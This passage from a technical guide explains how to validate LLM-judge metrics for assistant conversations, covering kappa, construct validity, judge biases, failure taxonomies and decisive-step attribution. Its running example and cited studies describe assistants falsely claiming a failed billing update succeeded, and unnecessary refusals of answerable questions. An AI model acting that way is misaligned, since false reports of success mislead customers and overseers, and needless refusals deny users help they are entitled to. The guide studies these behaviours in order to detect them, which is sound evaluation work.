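| `forgotten_information` | 0.1% | 3% |

A decision model may not calculate its probabilities in exactly this way, but it has to divide the same total among the same three labels. The developer sees 90% for `unfinished_request` and no sign that anything is missing. A calibration test won't reveal the problem either if every conversation in the test has a fault from the list.

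Separate yes/no questions avoid this, because the model can give all three defects a low probability. The developer can also add a general question, such as whether the assistant did anything that a reasonable customer would complain about. If the general question gets a probability of 0.9 and none of the specific ones exceeds 0.1, a person should read the conversation, since it may contain a type of failure missing from the list.

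## Whether a metric measures what its name says

A team that sees an average completeness score of 0.9 will usually conclude that its assistant finishes most of what customers ask for. That conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the property in its name. Construct validity is harder to check than reliability, the degree to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same conversation agree. A judge's scores can be consistent across runs and agree with those of other judges and people, even when none of the scores measure the property the metric is named for.

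A judge that evaluates the running example without the tool record may well return `complete` ten times out of ten, even though the address is wrong. Two other judges could agree with it, and so could a person who reads only the six messages.

An unreliable judge cannot be accurate on every conversation. If it switches between `complete` and `incomplete` on the same transcript, some of its answers must be wrong. Checking reliability first makes sense because it requires only a second run and no reference labels.

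### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations to which two evaluators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two evaluators who nearly always say "complete" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each used the labels at the same rates as before but assigned them without looking at the conversations. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In these two invented tests, a judge and a person each label 100 conversations:

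| | Few failures | Many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both say complete | 90 | 45 |
| Only the judge says complete | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person says complete | 5 | 5 |
| Both say incomplete | 0 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

In the test with few failures, each evaluator labels 95 conversations complete. By chance, both would choose "complete" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and "incomplete" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree in 90.5% of cases. The judge does no better than chance and finds none of the five failures. In the other test, it makes just as many mistakes but finds 45 of the 50 failures.

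When failures are rare, though, kappa depends on very few conversations. If the judge had flagged one of the five real failures instead of one false alarm, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.16. Two such changes would have raised it to 0.37. A team should publish the counts along with kappa and include enough failures in its test to make kappa stable.

Even trained people can produce this pattern. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three people rate each of 5,364 model replies for qualities such as helpfulness. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction and works with any number of raters and with ordered scales, averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that such measures are unreliable when most ratings are the same, so the low alpha does not prove that the raters were careless.

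### The same judge, asked again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two replies for each of 29 tasks. Each model judged every pair 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

The instability rate averaged 13.6% but was concentrated in some of the tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

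At a temperature of 0, which makes a model favor its most probable token, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks (kappa of 0.51). In a smaller test, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

These rates probably overstate how often a typical conversational metric would change its verdict. Yagubyan deliberately chose replies of similar quality, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the two replies also varied from run to run, so a judge that favors whichever comes first would change its verdict even if it were otherwise consistent. Metrics that evaluate one conversation at a time don't have this source of inconsistency.

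The ratings of single replies are closer to what `ConversationalGEval` does. In those ratings, the judges' scores varied between runs, giving a single rating a margin of error of about 1.2 points out of 10. That would be 0.12 on DeepEval's scale, enough to change a conversation's score from 0.45 to a pass at the default threshold.

Repeating the judgment reduces this kind of noise. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority over 50 runs 95% of the time on average, although the unstable tasks needed more runs. But this comparison only measures agreement with the judge's own usual answer. If a judge usually accepts the false claim at turn 6 of the running example, a vote over 11 runs will accept it more often than a single run would.

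### Consistent but biased judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found judges with this problem in a much larger study, *Reliability without Validity*. They had 21 judges from nine providers choose between pairs of replies from three benchmarks, and collected about 541,000 judgments, all at a temperature of 0. The benchmarks were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct answers) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs in which one reply is the accepted choice).

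Position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from one half when each pair is shown in both orders. Test-retest reliability is agreement across three to five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the judges, including DeepEval's default, GPT-5.4, which ran with reasoning turned off.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench |
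|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased. Its position bias of 0.192 means that replies in one position won about 69% of the time, although each reply appeared equally often in both positions. A team that chose its judge by repeatability alone would have picked Qwen over Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed far better with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

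Kappa also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge's record of matching people's preferences is therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect a change of billing address.

Norman and colleagues emphasize that judges on MT-Bench agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest, since the raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. Anyone who reports both measures should calculate them on the same conversations.

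### Agreement on whole conversations

Evidence about longer conversations is more mixed. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine assistants on 2,620 problems. In each, a simulated user makes a vague request, answers the assistant's questions and then makes two follow-up requests. One judge prompt covers task success, meaning whether the assistant fully met a given request. Five others rate consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, each on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

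The judge agreed with people better on whether the assistant had done the job than on how well it had behaved. Kappa was 0.68 for task success, while weighted kappa was 0.53 for the five quality ratings, even though weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements only lightly. The penalty here is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a judge that gives 0 where a person gives 1 incurs 16 times the penalty of one that gives 0.75.

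Agreement can be much lower when the criterion is open-ended. *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, compared judges with people on social dialogue among several speakers with distinct personas. The judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.11 to 0.17. They could detect extreme changes of topic but preferred lines that sounded like an AI assistant to natural dialogue.

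*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 209 conversations with 12 to 76 turns, reports much higher agreement. Three judges made 77,481 decisions about whether a reply met a particular requirement, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two evaluators, was 0.835. GPT-5.2 was one of the three, so the same model appears in studies with near-random and very high agreement.

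The two results are compatible because the 0.835 measures agreement among the judges, while the 0.11 to 0.17 measures agreement between judges and people. Three judges with the same preference for assistant-like language could agree on every social dialogue and still disagree with the people who read them.

The questions were also very different. In one of the benchmark's conversations, the user mentions a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. Lilies are toxic to cats, so recommending them is an error. Ye and colleagues fixed the answer and the requirements before judging began, and gave the judges notes on borderline cases. Judges have much less room to disagree about whether a reply recommends lilies than about whether a line suits a group conversation. The high figure is good evidence that judges apply narrow written criteria consistently, but people still have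 to check that the criteria are right and the judges' shared answers are correct.

### High quality, no result

Even when a judge applies its criteria reasonably well, the score can measure something other than what the reader assumes. Gholami and colleagues ranked the nine assistants by a combined score from their five quality ratings, and then by the share of requests each one fulfilled. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality (0.817) but second to last for task success (56.3%). GLM-5.2 came second for task success and seventh for quality.

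In one conversation, the user wanted to know about a Samsung phone, but the tool's list of brands broke off before it reached Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini requested the same list again and gave up, and it gave up on both follow-up requests too. It failed all three, yet it received full marks for correctness, consistency and relevance, and 0.75 for efficiency and adaptability:

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.925

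Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It scored only 0.60 for quality, but the judge for task success passed all three requests. Which assistant did better depends on whether the team wants answers that stay within the tool record or answers that help the user even if they go beyond it. Neither score can be used to decide that, and Gholami and colleagues don't say which they prefer.

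GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 0.9 for quality in 63 conversations in which it failed every request. The correlation of 0.23 is imprecise because it is based on only nine assistants, but the examples show why the rankings differ. An assistant that makes few tool calls and never contradicts them can look consistent and efficient without completing any requests.

One remedy is to let a decisive failure override everything else. Ye and colleagues use a gate, a yes/no question about the main conclusion, in three of the six task types in their benchmark. If the assistant recommends lilies to the cat owner, the score is zero, no matter how many other details are right.

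The task success metric also has a validity problem, because the judge receives only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request. In one case, a tool had returned a balance of 2.50 ETH (a cryptocurrency) for the user's digital wallet. When the user asked for a breakdown, a different tool returned an empty list and the assistant repeated the earlier figure. The judge failed the request on the grounds that the figure was fabricated. The figure came from the first tool, although the assistant should still have explained why the two tools disagreed.

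All nine assistants did worse on follow-up requests than on the first one. For Claude Opus 4.8, success fell from 74.7% to 65.4% and 68.6%. Some of the drop may come from evidence that the judge never received, rather than from assistants losing track as conversations go on. Gholami and colleagues did not measure how much of the drop this explains.

### Completeness is not correctness

Names such as "completeness" have an everyday meaning as well as the one in the judge's prompt. In Phoenix, a request is complete if the assistant delivers an answer, even a wrong one. It is incomplete if the assistant refuses, asks for clarification or reports a problem, and a request the customer withdraws doesn't count. The correct label is therefore `complete` when the assistant gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and `incomplete` when it rightly refuses to reveal another customer's address.

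In Arize's 45-conversation test of this metric, some judges confused the two meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made four errors, each time labeling a conversation `incomplete` when it was `complete` in the answer key. In three of these conversations, the assistant had given a wrong answer or answered without the context it needed. In the fourth, the assistant claimed to have taken an action, but there was no tool record to check. These labels are sensible by everyday standards, but they concern correctness and evidence, which this metric excludes.

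GPT-4o-mini made seven errors, some too strict and some too lenient. It rejected a wrong answer that the assistant had delivered and counted a withdrawn request as unfinished, but it also accepted four conversations with unfinished work. Those four errors raise the assistant's completeness rate, while Claude's errors lower it, so a team that switched from GPT-4o-mini to Claude could see the rate fall although the assistant had not changed.

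GPT-5.6's perfect result suggests that a newer judge can distinguish the two properties when the prompt defines them clearly. However, a judge with a true error rate of 6% would have about a 1 in 16 chance of getting all 45 randomly chosen conversations right. The result also shows only that the judge follows Arize's definition. A manager who reads the completeness rate as the share of customers who got a correct answer will be misled even if the judge makes no errors. The team needs a separate metric for correctness, or at least a note beside the number explaining what it leaves out.

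### When only the scale is wrong

Sometimes a judge ranks conversations well but gives scores that are too high or too low. *MELISSA*, a paper from a 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, describes a method for evaluating long conversations in parts and correcting the judge's scores with human ratings. On 100 AI-conducted technical interviews rated by experts, the correction alone reduced the error by more than half. GPT-4o-mini with the correction did better than Claude 3.5 without it.

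For example, suppose experts rate four interviews 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the judge rates them 6, 7, 8 and 9. Raw agreement is zero because none of the judge's ratings match the experts', but the judge ranks the interviews in the same order as the experts. Subtracting 2 from each of the judge's ratings would make them all match.

The judges that Ye and colleagues compared show the same pattern in milder form. Qwen 3.6 gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the others, but all three ranked the 22 tested model configurations almost identically. Such a difference hardly matters to a team that keeps the same judge and only wants to know which version of its assistant is better. But it can decide whether a conversation passes a threshold of 0.5.

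The correction can't fix a judge that measures the wrong property. If the experts rated technical knowledge and the judge responded mainly to fluent speech, shifting its scores would bring the averages together but still rank fluent candidates with weak knowledge above knowledgeable candidates who speak hesitantly. As with a cutoff, the team should also test the correction on fresh conversations. Adding more judging steps doesn't reliably help either. In the interviews, a further audit of the scores had mixed results and often made good scores worse.

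### Style, length and self-preference

The preference for assistant-like language that Samanta and colleagues found may also affect judgments of users. Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the user's side of 622 human-written conversations from an older benchmark and of conversations with simulated users. It gave the simulated users a higher realism score (about 0.76) than the human-written text (0.58, or 0.61 without the shortest items).

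Part of the difference comes from the conversations themselves. The simulated ones were longer, had more follow-up questions and involved a different assistant. People wrote the others for a benchmark, and may sound less natural there than in real life. Still, a team that used this score to improve its simulated users would reward long, cooperative messages, and could end up testing its assistant on customers who are unusually easy to help.

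Length on its own seems to matter less than it once did, at least when judges compare two replies. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They used a single prompt, so the result may not hold for others. Tapwal and colleagues found that small judges did respond to padding. Neither study tested whether a judge favors a 40-turn conversation over a 10-turn one.

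Human labels can also depend on surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given both replies, these predictors picked the one people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An 80% agreement rate with people on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a judge's skill than it appears. The same check is useful for a team's own reference labels. If the number of turns predicts most of them, a judge could match those labels without understanding the conversations.

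Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text from its own model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared judges' ratings of single replies with human ratings to separate favoritism from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies, and those of related models, higher than the human ratings justified. In long conversations, Ye and colleagues found that judges favored models from their own family by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study's narrow criteria may partly explain this, because a judge that checks only for a specific detail, such as lilies, has less opportunity to reward a familiar style than one asked a broad question about helpfulness. A team whose assistant and judge come from the same company should therefore compare a sample of the scores with those from another judge and from people.

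### Changing the property and judging again

Editing a conversation and judging it again, the method for testing a reason string, can also test validity. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must meet two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the property alone, and it should change after an edit that changes the property enough to call for a different verdict:

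invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

responsiveness = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Reporting only invariance or only responsiveness is not enough. A judge that labels every conversation `complete` has an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, while one that changes its answer after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a responsiveness of 1. Averaging the two measures would give both judges 0.5, even though neither evaluates the conversation.

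Chen and colleagues applied the test to scientific claims, and the property they chose was whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it firmer, for instance by removing "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people labeled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits whose effect a majority of the labelers confirmed.

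Seven judges then graded the claims, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it firmer. They detected the removal of a cautious word least often, at 21%.

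Nobody knows yet whether judges do as badly on conversations. The study used single sentences, and most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. But the weakness would matter when judging false claims of success, because "I've requested the change" and "the address is now up to date" differ mainly in how firmly they commit the assistant. In the running example, an assistant whose request returned an error might be excused for saying the first sentence but not the second.

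A team can run the same kind of test on its own metrics, provided it decides in advance what each edit should do. These are the expected results for the running example when the judge has the tool record:

| Edit | Completeness | Knowledge retention |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different street name throughout | No change | No change |
| Make the assistant's wording more formal | No change | No change |
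| Let the billing function succeed | Becomes complete | No change |
| Have turn 4 confirm the address instead of asking for it | No change | The fault disappears |

Each of the last two edits should affect one metric but not the other. If both scores rise after either edit, the judge may be rating the whole conversation and returning that rating under two names. If the completeness score stays the same when the billing function succeeds, the judge may be relying on the assistant's claim at turn 6, which is the same in both versions. A team should repeat the test on a few dozen conversations, with several runs of each version.

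People should also check edits that look harmless. Chen and colleagues planned to include padding in their edits, but the model that wrote them added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, their three readers could not agree on whether a more detailed description changed a sentence's claim. The researchers left both padding and more detailed descriptions out of the results.

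## From a low score to a type of failure

A team that runs several metrics often uses the scores to sort its failed conversations. A conversation with a low completeness score goes into the pile for unfinished requests, and one with a low knowledge retention score goes into the pile for forgotten information. The sizes of the piles then tell the team what to fix first. This method depends on four assumptions:

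1. The score is correctly low.
2. It is low because of the property in the metric's name.
3. Only one defect lowered it.
4. The team's list of failure types contains that defect.

If all four conditions hold, the conversation has the type of failure that the metric's name suggests. Suppose each condition holds in 90% of the low-scoring conversations where the earlier ones hold. Then all four hold in about 66% of low-scoring conversations (0.9⁴). Some of the labels on the rest will be right by chance, but the team can't tell which.

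### The assumptions and the running example

A low score can be wrong. If the billing update had worked but the judge had not received its result, a strict judge might have counted the address change as unfinished. In ToolTurns, the judge similarly marked a request as failed because it had not received an earlier tool result.

The score can also be right, but low for a reason that the metric's name doesn't suggest. In the running example, a judge may lower turn relevancy because the assistant repeats a question at turn 4, although the fault is forgetting. A team that sorted failures by metric name would record an irrelevant reply and might instruct the assistant to stay on topic, which would not help it remember. Phoenix counts even a justified refusal as `incomplete`, so the requests with that label will include some refusals that don't need fixing.

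Defects and scores don't match one to one either. The repeated question can lower both knowledge retention and turn relevancy, so one defect is counted under two metrics. A custom metric for overall helpfulness could fall because of all three defects in the example, and its score wouldn't show how much each contributed.

A defect can even raise a score. If the judge cannot see the tool record and accepts the claim at turn 6, it scores completeness at 1.0, where an honest reply would have scored 0.5. If an update made the assistant misreport failed calls more often, this judge would mark fewer requests as unfinished, and the team would think the assistant had improved.

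Finally, a team that uses only completeness, knowledge retention and turn relevancy has no category for false claims. Even with the full tool record, it would classify the running example as an unfinished request or forgotten information. Its figures would not include the false confirmation, which leaves the customer with no reason to check the address.

### Which conversations get sorted, and where

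Teams usually sort only the conversations that score below a pass threshold. The running example passes all three metrics at DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5, so these teams would not sort it.

The threshold also hides some types of failure more than others. Suppose the assistant forgets one detail in each of 100 conversations. Fifty have three assistant replies and score 0.67 for knowledge retention, and fifty have ten replies and score 0.9. In 60 further conversations, the assistant completes one of two requests and scores 0.5 for completeness. At a threshold of 0.7, the ten-reply conversations pass, so the team sorts 60 unfinished requests and only 50 cases of forgetting, even though forgetting is more common. Reading a random sample of the conversations that passed would reveal such missing cases.

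Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often starts from failures too. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, applies its failure analysis only to runs that missed the benchmark's success criterion. This is reasonable if the criterion is reliable. But the model that classifies the failures also receives the reasoning behind the failing verdict. If that reasoning leaves out a false claim, the classifier may miss it too, so agreement between the classification and the verdict's reasoning is weak evidence that either is right.

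When a conversation fails several metrics, some teams classify the failure by the lowest score. In the running example, completeness (0.5) is lower than knowledge retention (0.67), so the type would be "unfinished request". If the customer had asked for two more things in the first message and the assistant had done both at turn 2, completeness would rise to 3/4, or 0.75, while knowledge retention would stay at 0.67. The type would change to "forgotten information", although the conversation would still have the same three defects.

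Mixing tools makes this worse because Phoenix scores any incomplete conversation 0, so its completeness check would nearly always give the lowest score. It is safer to set a separate threshold for each metric and record every metric the conversation fails, although the same defect may then appear under two metrics.

### Asking the judge for the type

A developer can also skip the scores and ask the judge to name the failure. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested how well judges do this. They built pairs of conversations about the same document, in which the assistant makes exactly one mistake in one of the two conversations. The judge has to say which conversation is better, which reply in the worse one contains the flaw, and what type of flaw it is. It gets credit only if all three answers are right:

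credit = 1 if conversation, reply and type are all correct, otherwise 0

The list has seven types. The last column shows how many pairs of each type are in the final set of 652.

| Type | What the assistant does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts something correct that it said earlier | 88 |
| Evasion | Sounds informative but avoids the main point | 108 |
| Disorganized answer | Buries the answer among lesser details | 30 |
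| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't contain | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an instruction the user gave early on | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Says it can't answer, although the document has the answer | 140 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations from turn-by-turn plans, using machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings as the documents. When one conversation in a pair contained a fabricated answer, the user in the other also asked something the document couldn't answer, but the assistant admitted that it couldn't be answered from the document. Otherwise, a judge could have spotted the worse conversation from the user's questions alone.

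GPT-5.5 also checked that each plan made sense, that the flaw appeared only where intended, and that the document supported everything else the assistant said. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs on which all the judges had the same result, 17 that people had found faulty or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the rest, which were the most likely to have wrong labels. Disorganized answers were the hardest to produce. Of 174 attempts, 130 failed the check that the conversations followed their plans, mostly because the answer meant to be disorganized was still clear.

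Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges and rated judges and pairs on one scale, much as chess players are rated. If θ stands for strength, the chance that a judge gets full credit on a pair is:

p(full credit) = θ(judge) / (θ(judge) + θ(pair))

On the published scale, a judge rated 400 points above a pair is ten times as strong, so its chance is 10/11, or 91%. Missing clarifications were the hardest type, with a median rating of 1525, and unnecessary refusals were among the easiest, at 849. The ratings imply these chances of full credit on a median pair:

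| Judge | Rating | Missing clarification | Unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 65% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

GPT-5.4, DeepEval's default judge, is therefore close to perfect on one type and wrong about a third of the time on another. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference.

### The right conversation for the wrong reason

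Choosing the better conversation is much easier than getting full credit. With three replies in each conversation, a judge that guesses has a 1/2 chance of choosing the better conversation but only a 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/42 chance of getting full credit.

Tang and colleagues mainly report ratings instead of percentages, so the gap is easiest to see in one of their examples. A user asks how the risks of a company's two businesses are connected, and the assistant's reply evades the question. Of the 21 judges, 17 chose the better conversation, but only 13 of those got all three parts right, while the other four identified the wrong reply as the faulty one.

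All 21 judges named evasion as the type in this example, but the weaker judges overused that label on the other pairs. The worst of them chose it about 42 percentage points too often. The weakest judges chose missing clarification about 15 points too rarely and unnecessary refusal about 18 points too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 2 points on every type. In another example, gpt-oss-20b found the right conversation and the right reply but labeled an unnecessary refusal as evasion. Its correct answer on the company's risks may reflect this tendency more than an understanding of the flaw.

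A judge with this bias can lead a team to work on evasive answers when the most common fault is unnecessary refusal. Evasion makes up about 17% of the final set and unnecessary refusal about 21%. With errors as large as those of the weakest judges, the measured shares would be about 58% and 3%.

A better prompt may not fix this. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in four ways, adding, for example, rules for telling evasion from similar types and an instruction to compare several candidate types before choosing. None of the rewrites made it as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 were with the original prompt. They conclude that developers should change the judge instead of tuning the prompt, although they tested the rewrites on only one model.

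The model that wrote the conversations also had an advantage as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer for a smaller set of conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

The reference labels are good but imperfect. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found problems in 17, or 14%. Eleven of the 17 were supposed to show a missing clarification, so problems with the labels may account for some of the difficulty of that type. The paper describes the 120 pairs as a random sample in one place and as pairs already suspected of errors in another, so 14% may overstate the error rate for the whole set.

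Conversational metrics usually evaluate one conversation at a time. Tang and colleagues also tested this setup on 100 of the pairs, with the judges scoring each conversation alone from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones, but for the three weakest judges the difference was less than 1 point. With one of those judges, many flawed conversations would score about as high as sound ones, and a team that examined only low-scoring conversations would miss them.

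In RankJudge, the worse conversation always has exactly one flaw, which is one of the seven listed types, and the prompt for comparing a pair includes this information. A real conversation may have no flaws, several, or one that isn't on the list. The three defects in the running example fit the seven types poorly. The list covers forgotten instructions but not forgotten facts, such as an address. But RankJudge uses deliberately subtle flaws, so a judge may do better on a support assistant's more obvious mistakes.

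### What people and judges agree on in agent runs

Researchers who study agents face the same problem with longer records. A run can fill hundreds of pages and involve several agents. Four datasets and a list of failure modes show how well people and models can identify what went wrong.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a list of 14 failure modes based on people's reading of 150 runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. Three experts named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the same labels for 220 failed runs in TraceElephant, which also records each agent's full input.

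In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people marked the type and location of every error in 148 runs. *ATBench* (2026) covers unsafe runs. To test its categories, three graduate students independently labeled 50 of those runs.

| Work | What to name | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure modes | κ of 0.88 with one another | κ of 0.77 with people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responsible agent | Unsure of 15–30% of their labels | 53.5% correct |
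| Zhang and colleagues | Decisive step | Unsure of 15–30% of their labels | 14.2% correct |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | Responsible agent | α of 0.72 | 65.9% correct |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | Decisive step | α of 0.64 | 30.3% correct |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Type and location of errors | High agreement reported | 18% on research tasks, 5% on software tasks |
| *ATBench* | Failure mode | 67.3% match the reference label | 16.5% correct |

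MAST has by far the best agreement figures, but its kappa of 0.88 comes from people who had revised the definitions together over several rounds. On systems they had not used for those revisions, kappa was 0.79. The model's kappa was 0.77 with examples in the prompt and 0.58 without them. A team that writes a list of labels and gives it to a judge without examples can expect a kappa closer to 0.58, and possibly lower.

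For the other datasets, the judge had a harder task because it had to find the fault as well as name it. Many of the judges are also old. The best model on TRAIL was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. But people disagree too, especially about the type of failure. In *ATBench*, the students matched the reference label in 84.7% of cases for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the harm it could cause, and 67.3% for the failure mode. The failure modes were closer in meaning and easier to confuse.

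Models also have trouble with longer and more complicated lists of failure types. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled failures in six kinds of task. Their kappa on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, and *BenchTrace* attributes the lower agreement on two of the tasks to their more complex lists. These figures cover only failures that both models had found in roughly the same place and considered important, so the models could disagree about the type even when they agreed on the location. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports disagreements among judges that received the same definitions and material.

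The evidence a judge sees matters at least as much as its list of failure types. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from TraceElephant, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that developers can't reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only what the agents wrote.

One result goes against the advice to ask a separate question about each type of failure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a judge that sorts failed agent runs into 12 types of failure. Asking a yes/no question about each type took 12 times as many calls and worked worse than using one prompt that listed them all. Seeing the whole list may help a judge tell similar types apart. But with separate questions, finding one defect doesn't keep the judge from reporting another, so a team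 should try both methods on conversations that people have labeled.

### One failure or several

TRAIL also shows that a failed run rarely has only one defect. Deshpande and colleagues found 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of 5.68 per run. Judges were particularly bad at recognizing context handling failures, which include forgetting earlier information or instructions. Nearly every model scored 0 on this type, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of only 0.18. The repeated question in the running example is a simple case of this failure.

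Some newer research therefore allows several labels. In *ASCon* (2026), the correct answer for a failed run is a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and failure modes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also allows several, because a failure can have several causes that interact. Using several labels describes failures more accurately but makes it harder to decide what to fix first, because a developer who sees six errors in a run wants to know which of them made it fail.

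Zhang and colleagues answer this with a thought experiment. Imagine correcting one step and letting the run continue from there:

step t is decisive if the run failed, but would have succeeded with step t corrected

A run can have several decisive steps, and they choose the earliest. In the running example, suppose success means that the shop has the new address. If the assistant didn't ask for the address again in turn 4, the customer would have one less message to send, but the billing function would probably still fail, so the repeated question is not decisive. The earliest step that could change the outcome is turn 6, where the assistant could have tried the update again or passed the case to a colleague.

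Which failure is decisive depends on how success is defined. If the customer only needs to know the true state of the account, an honest reply at turn 6 would be enough, and the decisive failure would be the false claim. If the address has to be changed, an honest reply would not be enough, and the decisive failure would be the unfinished request. Two careful annotators could therefore choose the same turn but assign it different failure types.

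Chen and colleagues add a rule for correctable mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and another agent assigned to check it lets it through, they blame the checker, because the run could have recovered until then. In the example, the failed billing call could still have been harmless, because the assistant received the error before it replied, so this rule also places the failure at turn 6.

### The earliest failure and the one people notice

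Finding the first mistake in a conversation is quicker than working out which mistakes were decisive. *How do I debug multi-turn conversation traces?* (2025), on Husain's website hamel.dev, recommends judging whether the whole conversation met the user's goal and then noting only the first failure. Later failures often follow from the first, so fixing it may remove them too.

This works well when each fault causes the next. Suppose the assistant had misheard the address as 40 Alder Road, updated the account with it and then confirmed the wrong address. Correcting the first error would fix the rest. In the running example, however, the first failure is the repeated question at turn 4, and the other two defects don't depend on it. A reviewer who noted only the first would file the conversation under forgotten information and leave out the false claim and the unfinished request. Across many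 conversations, faults that tend to occur late, such as false confirmations, would seem rarer than they are. According to the entry, the shortcut is only a starting point, and experienced reviewers can note independent failures too.

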